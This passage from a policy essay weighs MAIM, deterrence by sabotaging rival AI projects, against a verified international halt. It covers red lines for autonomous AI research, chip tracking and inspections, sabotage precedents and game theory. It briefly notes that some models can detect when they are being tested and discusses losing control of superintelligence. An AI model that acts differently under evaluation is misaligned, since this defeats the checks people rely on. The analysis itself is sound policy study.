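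Hendrycks and Khoja argue that both points mistakenly treat MAIM as a system of retaliation. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, so it does not need to be able to strike back after an attack. The threat also does not depend on attribution, because a developer that expects somebody to ruin its training run has reason not to start, even if it could never prove who was responsible.

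This answers the objections in that form, because Wildeford and Delaney were partly picturing AI systems that attack countries, while MAIM concerns countries that attack AI projects. But retaliation and attribution still pose problems in other ways. Fear of retaliation by the victim may deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer even the risk of American dominance to a nuclear response.

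Attribution also matters for the ladder, because Hendrycks and Khoja want early acts of sabotage to send a message, and an anonymous act conveys very little. Engineers whose training run fails may blame a software fault, and a government that suspects sabotage but guesses wrong about its source may punish a country that did nothing. A saboteur that wants its warning understood may therefore have to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

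Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAD has lasted even though its own assumptions have often been strained. They also say that MAIM has less to achieve, because it would have to hold off superintelligence only for some years, until states could move to a regime they could verify better, while MAD has had to prevent nuclear war for generations.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Another reason resemblance to MAD is a poor test of MAIM is that states deter one another from many things without nuclear weapons. Abecassis uses a more general standard, based on works such as Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. He illustrates it with the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. The invasion is the unwanted action, the start of a large-scale attack is the implicit red line, and the threat is American military intervention and severe economic harm.

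Abecassis derives seven conditions from this framework and concludes that MAIM, as first proposed, does not reliably meet them. The conditions have to hold in both directions, because the United States and China would each be deterring the other.

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. If a state could gain a decisive advantage through AI without a recursion, a ban on recursion would not stop it.

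2. The deterrer can monitor the red line. It has to detect a crossing inside another country's project, and early enough to respond.

3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly. This is hard when progress is gradual, because a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing.

4. The rival believes that the deterrer has the means to carry out its threat. For deterrence by denial, it has to believe that sabotage would make the project fail, or at least make failure very likely.

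5. The rival believes that the deterrer has the will to act. Sabotage would cost the deterrer something too, including whatever the victim did in return, and the rival must expect it to go ahead anyway.

6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain. Superintelligence makes this condition unusually demanding. If a government valued world dominance at a hundred times the cost of its project, it would come out ahead on average even if sabotage succeeded nineteen times out of twenty.

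7. The rival responds to costs and benefits. It does not have to be perfectly rational, but it has to take the consequences into account. Cautious leaders might abandon a project that would probably fail, even if the average payoff favored trying. Leaders who believed that a rival was about to dominate them might accept almost any odds.

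## Could a breach be seen in time to act?

Deterrence by sabotage and a halt both work only if governments can detect a breach early enough to respond, whether the breach is a rival crossing a red line or a member of the halt cheating. The two strategies differ greatly in what governments would have to look for.

Under MAIM, intelligence agencies have to find out whether AI systems in another country have begun doing AI research on their own. The answer depends on how a company divides work between people and machines, which is hard to see from outside. A datacenter where AI systems design their successors might use the same chips and as much electricity as one where they write software for customers.

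Under a halt, inspectors look for chips, training runs and banned research. They can count chips, but research leaves fewer traces because a small team can test an idea on a few machines. But a halt forbids many steps on the way to superintelligence, so inspectors who miss one violation may still catch the next. MAIM's main red line comes much later, and a government that fails to see a rival cross it may not get another chance to act.

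### A missed advance and a false alarm

In an AI Frontiers article on observability, Jason Ross Arnold warns that governments could miss a real advance or act on a false alarm. American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new model design, and China would then reach superintelligence first. Or China might stockpile advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a surge toward superintelligence and sabotage the project.

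A government that acts on weak signs of a breach will attack more harmless projects, but waiting for proof makes it more likely to act too late. Without better information, it can reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other.

Arnold doubts that the information will be good enough. Agencies can count chips and datacenters, but this does not reveal better algorithms or ways of learning from less data. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which appeared in January 2025 and cost much less to develop than comparable American models, partly because of algorithmic advances, according to its developers. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief* that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek then let anyone examine the model, which a secret national project would not do.

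There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. A state that feared sabotage would have a motive to spread false information understating its progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That answers someone who prefers an unregulated race, but it is a weaker reply to someone who prefers a halt, because under a halt states would let inspectors in.

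### How much warning would a recursion give?

Abecassis argues that states which wait for AI systems capable of a recursion are reacting as late as they could. Autonomous software development would be acceptable under MAIM, but a company could use the same systems for AI research. That research might produce something decisive, such as a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Because the breakout time could be so short, rivals would have to watch more closely and respond faster than he thinks is possible in practice.

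States could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible. But Abecassis points out that frontier models tend to improve at many things at once, so a model trained to program better is probably also a better AI researcher, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training, by tuning it further or giving it software that lets it act as an agent. Foreign spies would have to judge these abilities with less information than the developers have.

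Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. Nobody has seen a recursion, so both sides are relying on forecasts. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a rival would have less than a year to disrupt a year-long recursion, because it would first have to notice the recursion, rule out innocent explanations and agree on a response. An escalation ladder also starts with mild measures that may not work. If research ran at ten times its present speed, each month of delay would allow ten months of progress at today's pace.

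They also think that an inexact red line can still deter. They say a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation with full autonomy would clearly justify sabotage. A cautious government might indeed stay well back from a line if it didn't know exactly where the line was. But this solves only the problem of communicating the line. The rival would still have to find out what was happening inside the project to know whether the line had been crossed.

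Better access would help with that, and MAIM's advocates want inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat requires a line that the deterrer can monitor, and the deterrer cannot monitor it without the inspections. He sees one way to avoid this, threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but he calls it apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

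Hendrycks and Khoja describe a more gradual process, in which states begin with spying and add verification later. They also suggest that inspections could eventually support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. For this to work, spying has to be good enough at the start. It may be good enough against American companies, given how lax their security is.

### The red line in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its Claude models were doing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a way to show the public what happens inside AI companies. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic grades tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads," meaning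 it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research in February and about 26 percent in August. None of the work measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic reported these figures itself, and Claude helped produce them. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

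OpenAI has the same ambition. It says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

By these accounts, neither company has crossed MAIM's main red line, because Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as *fully* autonomous research. But the figures show how hard the line would be to apply. A foreign agency would have to distinguish a supervisor who corrects the AI's work from one who only approves it, and decide how much of the research must be autonomous for the whole program to count as a recursion.

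Newer evidence comes from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate, which METR also considers very uncertain, that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI. Staff told METR that AI still contributed mainly by assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

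If METR is right, progress roughly doubled in speed without a recursion. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. A red line at full autonomy has the same weakness, because a state could gain a long lead over its rivals while people remained formally in charge of the research.

Even people with access to private data find such thresholds hard to judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak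 evidence.

The acceleration was even harder to see from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at publicly released models could reasonably think progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released, which METR learned about because Anthropic invited it in. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

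Events in 2026 therefore fit Abecassis's picture of gradual progress fairly well. AI took over more of the research month by month, and there was no obvious day on which another government could have declared the line crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly point out that the change took months and that outsiders with good access detected it. But those outsiders had been given their access, whereas a spy agency would have to get the same data from a company or government that was trying to hide it.

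### Finding the chips

A halt would let governments use many methods that MAIM's spies could not. Most begin with locating the chips.

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the defense of MAIM discussed above, think existing methods are good enough. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), they propose that governments require the leading chip producers to hand over records of everything they have made and sold. Inspectors would compare the total with the chips that known projects declare, and a large gap would suggest a hidden datacenter. They could also check satellite images and electricity use, since large datacenters need a lot of power.

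Scher and colleagues would also use intelligence agencies, mandatory reporting and tips from insiders to find chips that companies have already sold. Tracking only new production until it dwarfed the old stock would not be enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They also reject a voluntary register, because some owners would refuse to join and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

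A state could still hide a datacenter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors would struggle to find one that was underwater or otherwise concealed if its operators were careful. As backups, they suggest that governments keep chain-of-custody records, which follow each chip from owner to owner, and encourage whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that secret AI projects are expensive and may leave traces in purchases of chips and datacenter parts, and estimates that this kind of financial intelligence could be ready in less than a year.

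### Checking how people use the chips

Once inspectors have found a datacenter, they must check that its chips are running existing models rather than training new ones. Ideally, equipment in the datacenter would confirm this without revealing what the customers were doing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out how strict such checks would need to be. Operators could prove what the chips were doing for more than 95 percent of their computation, or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. Alternatively, inspectors could recompute the outputs so precisely that less than 0.01 percent of the capacity remained for hidden messages. Any one of these might slow covert training substantially, but the author knew of no prototype that met the standard.

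Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection" instead of waiting for this technology, and credit the idea to Hendrycks. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of how the company uses its chips, question employees, and use AI agents to search the records. Companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes, so Choussat and Khoja think inspectors could detect even autonomous AI research by examining the jobs that use the most compute. They compare this to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads on each other's bases.

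But inspectors in an AI company would often have to judge the purpose of an experiment, which is harder than counting warheads, and METR's difficulties at Anthropic suggest that reasonable people with good access could disagree. Inspectors would probably be much better at noticing a large unauthorized training run than at deciding whether a particular project had become too autonomous. They would also learn a rival's trade secrets. The proposal allows this on the assumption that spies can steal the secrets anyway.

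### Finding banned research

Research is the hardest part of a halt to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogs 28 possible verification methods, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s are half the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the training compute at which its monitoring begins (arithmetic). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

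Several facts help the inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers usually need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. Few people have the skills to advance the frontier, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. A ban would also frighten away investors and most researchers. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative.

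Some of Scher's methods are familiar from other fields. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and offer asylum to their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they already can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. Scher also suggests lie detectors, though he admits that scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening. A doubtful result might still give investigators a reason to look further.

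Reviewers could also look for signs of secret research by searching the code of every declared training run for techniques that nobody had used before. A hidden team might discover a better algorithm on a small cluster but need a large one to make full use of it, and the large clusters would be under inspection. This method would not stop a state that also had a large hidden datacenter.

Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted methods do not explain. These tests could only raise suspicion, because nobody can predict exactly how capable a model should be, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

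| Method | How ready is it? | What might escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips and auditing sales | Choussat and Khoja think existing records would make it straightforward | Chips that buyers obtained before tracking began and never declared |
| Satellite images, power monitoring and searches for hidden sites | Governments can already use them | Small, underwater or well-disguised datacenters |
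| Inspectors inside AI companies | Needs political consent but no new technology | Projects at sites that nobody declared |
| Automated checks on chip use | Scher expects them to need significant research | Unmonitored chips and disguised work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Scher considers them easy to introduce | A small, loyal team, or a project run mostly by AI |
| Reviewing the code of declared training runs | Companies use similar tools to find bugs, which would need adapting | Discoveries that a state uses only on hidden chips |

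Governments could begin work on the weaker methods before agreeing to any halt. In a 2026 policy report, the American think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research.

Automation could also make a halt harder to verify. At present, a secret laboratory needs skilled people, who may talk to an inspector or defect. Scher warns that once AI systems can do most AI research, such a laboratory will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Restricting access to such models would partly help, but he doubts that companies could protect them from a powerful state. For this reason, he considers secret datacenters the hardest problem. The growth in AI-led research at Anthropic therefore brings MAIM's red line closer and makes a future halt harder to verify.

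### How better algorithms wear down a limit

A simple calculation shows how quickly better algorithms could weaken a halt that controlled only chips and training runs. It is not a forecast, and it assumes that a frontier training run uses 5×10^26 FLOP.

The largest run that MIRI's draft would normally permit is 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times smaller than the frontier run. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted run would match the frontier run's ability after ln 500 / ln 3, or about 5.7 years. If the factor were six, it would take ln 500 / ln 6, or about 3.5 years.

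Matching a 2026 frontier training run would not by itself mean building superintelligence. But even if every member obeyed the limit, it would no longer keep developers below the intended level.

Members could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. At the threefold yearly rate, work that needs sixteen H100s today would need about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They think nobody should monitor those computers, and they are not sure it would be possible.

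This is why the proposed halt restricts research as well as chips. If a ban cut research effort to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the 5.7 years in the example would become about 57. We don't know how closely progress actually tracks research effort, and one discovery as important as the transformer could use up two years of the margin. Still, even an imperfect ban could keep the training limits effective for much longer.

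An open withdrawal from the halt would be easy to detect, but other members might still have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan leaves the world's AI chips working, so a state that kept its datacenters might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on governments to act quickly when inspectors raise the alarm.

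## Would threatened sabotage stop a determined state?

Even if a government can detect a rival's bid for superintelligence in time, MAIM deters the bid only if the rival expects sabotage to ruin the project. Four of Abecassis's conditions for deterrence affect that expectation. They concern the saboteur's means and will, the size of the threatened loss, and how the rival's leaders respond to it. Most critics of MAIM accept that a superpower could damage a rival's AI project, but many think the damage would only delay it.

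### What saboteurs could reach

Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM on the "relative ease" of sabotaging a large AI project, which has exposed datacenters, lax security and a fragile chip supply. Sabotage might also do harm without stopping the project. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could tamper with an American training run, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to trust the finished model with the military work that a decisive advantage depends on.

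Michael Mazarr, whose writing on deterrence Abecassis used for his conditions, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Saboteurs would have fewer targets if only a handful of sites could run a recursion. But nobody outside the AI companies knows how many sites could, and the number will probably grow as they build more datacenters and learn to spread one training run across several.

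Cutting off the supply of chips would work more slowly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in 2025 Wildeford and Delaney still put China only about six months behind. Those controls had gaps, so a complete cutoff would hurt more. But chips already installed would keep working, and a state in the middle of a recursion might need them for only a few more months. The obvious way to cut off American companies would be to stop Taiwan's exports, which would itself be a major crisis.

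### Delay or denial?

Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, concludes that several kinds of attack would each probably delay a project without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference well before the run ended and could return to the last version saved before the damage. Malicious software that destroys hardware would have to reach chips of different makes, run by different organizations, and operators could limit the harm by switching off the power. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles and drones, and the saboteur would need more nerve to launch such an attack because everyone would know about it.

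Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined government could rebuild what it had lost, move training to other sites or put its datacenters underground. All of this would take time that a rival could use to catch up.

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but he admits that the sample is limited. The outcomes also depend on what the designers and referees assume about how well sabotage works, so the exercises are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

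How much a delay matters depends on which danger the saboteur fears. A monopoly requires a lead, so sabotage can prevent a monopoly without ending the project, provided the delay is at least as long as the lead. If the United States were six months ahead, a six-month setback would let China draw level. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues similarly that the gap between two countries endangers the weaker one, so stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap.

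In the exercises, however, sabotage slowed both sides, which need not change who is ahead. The leader can also rebuild, so the saboteur would have to keep attacking a target that learned from each attack. If the saboteur's main fear is that humans will lose control of AI, catching up does not help, and a delay only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to make AI safer or to negotiate.

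### Iran's attacks on Amazon's datacenters

Iran attacked datacenters in 2026, though not to slow down AI research. On March 1, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

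*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because of the role of such centers in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities." The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions. It is not publicly known whether the strikes disrupted any of that work, but they did disrupt banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

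The damage lasted for months. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services there (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). Cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. The whole Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). By then most customers were working from other regions, where they had restored backups or copied the data they could still reach.

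This gives advocates of MAIM some support. A country much weaker than the United States knocked out two of the three zones in a major Amazon cloud region in one day, and more than six months later Amazon could not say when it would finish repairs.

Critics can also draw some support from this case. Customers who had kept their data in one place lost it permanently, but those with copies elsewhere lost only time. An AI company that stored its models in several countries would probably lose only time too. The delay could be long, though, because moving a frontier training run would require tens of thousands of unused chips, which makes it harder than moving a bank's records.

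The attacks are weaker evidence about deterrence. Iran was already at war, and it struck datacenters in two small neighboring countries rather than in a nuclear power. The attacks have also not clearly deterred investors. Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas. The Gulf may be a partial exception. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but more than a year later nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The war may be one reason, but large contracts can stall for many others.

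### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

Preventive attacks on nuclear programs, which Hendrycks and Khoja themselves invoke, are a closer precedent, because the attackers meant to stop a technology.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. Supporters of the raid argue that it cut off Iraq's route to plutonium and delayed an Iraqi bomb by years. Critics answer that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs, and that the raid drove Saddam Hussein to begin a larger secret program to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the scale of that program only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq never built a bomb, in large part because of the war and the inspections that followed.

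Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was discovered in 2010 after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. Abecassis cites it as a successful attack with limited reach, since it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Iran replaced the broken machines and later enriched more uranium than before. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

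In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

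In all three cases the target country continued or restarted its work, and in two of them outsiders knew less about the program after the attack than before it. This loss of knowledge would be especially harmful to MAIM, which needs rivals to keep their projects visible. Iran had also enriched uranium despite years of threatened attack, though it may have stopped short of building a bomb partly out of fear.

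Sabotage could set back an AI project more than these precedents suggest. A delay of one or two years is modest for a nuclear program that takes decades, but longer than any country's lead in AI in 2025. A country that cannot make advanced chips will also find them harder to replace than centrifuges.

But the precedents could just as easily make sabotage look more effective than it would be against AI. Developers can copy a trained model to another site, but they can't copy a stock of uranium. The attackers also chose countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it, when China had far less ability to hit back than it has now.

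### The cost of giving up

Even if sabotage were sure to work, the threat of it might not persuade a state to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this argument for RAND in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote and answer. A state loses its project whether it abandons the project or continues and is sabotaged. If those are the only two outcomes, the threat gives the state no reason to stop. Since there is always some chance that the sabotage will fail or come too late, the state does better to continue.

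Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the attack. A state that takes the threat seriously might therefore speed up its development.

However, a state would lose somewhat less by giving up than by being attacked. Under MAIM, it has to give up only its bid for dominance. It could keep its datacenters and go on selling ordinary AI services, whereas an attack might destroy the datacenters too. It would also save whatever it would have spent on the project before the attack. Giving up looks better still if the rival would then stop as well, because the state would gain some safety in return, but a threat of sabotage alone includes no commitment by the rival to stop.

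Whether these differences are large enough depends on what the state hopes to gain. Abecassis thinks the threat of delay alone is too weak when a rival might gain world dominance. A deterrer would then have to threaten punishment instead.

The state's leaders also have to be able to respond to the threat. Abecassis warns that in a country where private companies develop AI, the government may let them continue because it fears that any interference would spoil its chance of winning. Delaney notes that independent companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, although he expects the US government to take charge if China begins to attack. A Chinese threat would therefore have to influence a government that may not itself have decided to build superintelligence.

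### Slowing, steering and exposing a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence. They assume for the sake of argument that a rival will pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences, and describe three things that threats of sabotage could still achieve.

Threats would slow the rival down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection even if no one attacked. They would also steer it toward safer methods. If other states reserved their worst threats for an intelligence recursion, the rival would have a reason to prefer slower research that people still directed. Threats would also expose the rival's intentions, because a state that fortified its project and refused to negotiate under increasing pressure would confirm that it was hostile. Others could then justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any real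 state would carry on under these conditions.

This is a lower standard than the original paper's, which was that no power would dare attempt a strategic monopoly. The first of the three effects is the most believable, since fortified datacenters are expensive and slow to build. Steering is harder, because a rival could pull ahead without a recursion, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest.

The claim about intentions looked stronger in 2025 than it does now, because Iran's strikes have given countries an innocent reason to bury datacenters. Officials in the Emirates have hinted that they may do so, and that country is unlikely to be preparing to dominate the world. Some strategists also recommend protection to keep the peace. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it, and to promise not to attack China's.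 Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He says peace held because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain vulnerable to one. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that secure nuclear arsenals preserved a balance of power, and that a secure superintelligence project could end it. Mazarr can set this worry aside because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so no single advance would let one country dominate. If he is wrong about that, his plan would protect the project that other countries most need to stop.

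### The absence of open sabotage

If states already behaved as MAIM describes, one might expect some sign of it, but Abecassis saw none in April 2025 apart from export controls. Mazarr later wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in those terms. Iran's strikes do not change this, because Iran was attacking its enemy's computing services, not an attempt to build superintelligence. States may still have carried out sabotage in secret.

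OpenAI and Anthropic don't act as if sabotage deters them, though they may be mistaken about the danger. A developer that expected automated research to provoke an attack would probably keep quiet about it, yet OpenAI has announced a date by which it hopes to have an AI researcher, and Anthropic publishes estimates of how much of its research Claude leads. Defenders of MAIM can reasonably say that there have been no attacks because nobody has crossed the red line yet, but that doesn't explain why these companies aren't afraid of provoking one.

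China may also see no need to threaten sabotage. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking suggest that experts there expect a gradual competition, in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Mueller (2025) suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that China's leaders might also be content to let American companies go first and then copy them. He argues that deterrence depends more on how fast leaders believe AI is advancing than on how fast it actually is. If China doesn't want to threaten sabotage, such a threat can't hold back the United States, even if American datacenters are vulnerable.

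Beliefs could change quickly if one side suddenly pulled ahead, so the current calm is only weak evidence about the future. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does come to expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will turn out to describe the world.

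Delaney's figures are one analyst's guesses, but multiplying the first two gives a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause a serious delay. By these estimates, sabotage is considerably more likely to cause a serious delay than to make the United States back down.

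## When would states gain more by keeping a halt than by racing?

Neither a treaty nor a threat of sabotage will restrain a government that still expects to do better by racing. Several researchers have tried to work out when a government would expect that, using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some conclude that a halt can serve each state's own interest, while another concludes that even the prospect of extinction would not slow the race. They disagree more about what happens to a state that waits than about the mathematics.

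### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can still be bad for every player. A halt between the United States and China would be an equilibrium if each government preferred to hold back as long as the other did.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium. Yet both would be better off if both kept silent. People who consider a halt hopeless usually picture the AI race this way. In this picture, a state would race if its rival raced, to avoid domination, and also if its rival stopped, because it could then win.

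In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only if it expects the other to defect. The game has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

*Against racing to AGI* first models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that it is a trust dilemma, in which each state gains most by halting if the other halts too. Which game applies depends on how each state ranks the outcomes, not on the size of the payoffs.

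| What the states do | Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoffs in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing because a race makes catastrophe more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone because the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, and they raise the payoff for mutual restraint because cooperation could reduce the risk of war as well as the risks from AI. The danger of a two-sided race gets most of the attention, but it does not by itself remove the temptation to cheat, because each state would still prefer to race while its rival held back. A halt would be stable without enforcement only if governments believed that racing alone was worse than stopping together.

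### Would a state want to race alone?

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a well-informed state would not race to build superintelligence. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and Katzke and Futerman argue that this same assumption makes the project dangerous for the winner. Rivals who see such an advantage coming have reason to attack. To provide that advantage, the AI would have to outclass other countries' AI as well as their armies, which suggests very rapid progress and little time to develop methods of control. Even if the state kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country, including its elected government.

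They illustrate the pressure to race with an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. The government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If it became sure that China would hold back, it would stop, because building would carry a 10 percent risk and stopping would carry none.

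However, survival is the only payoff in the example. A government that also wanted the wealth and power of a safe victory might accept a 10 percent risk to get them. Katzke and Futerman rely on defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states care above all about surviving. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

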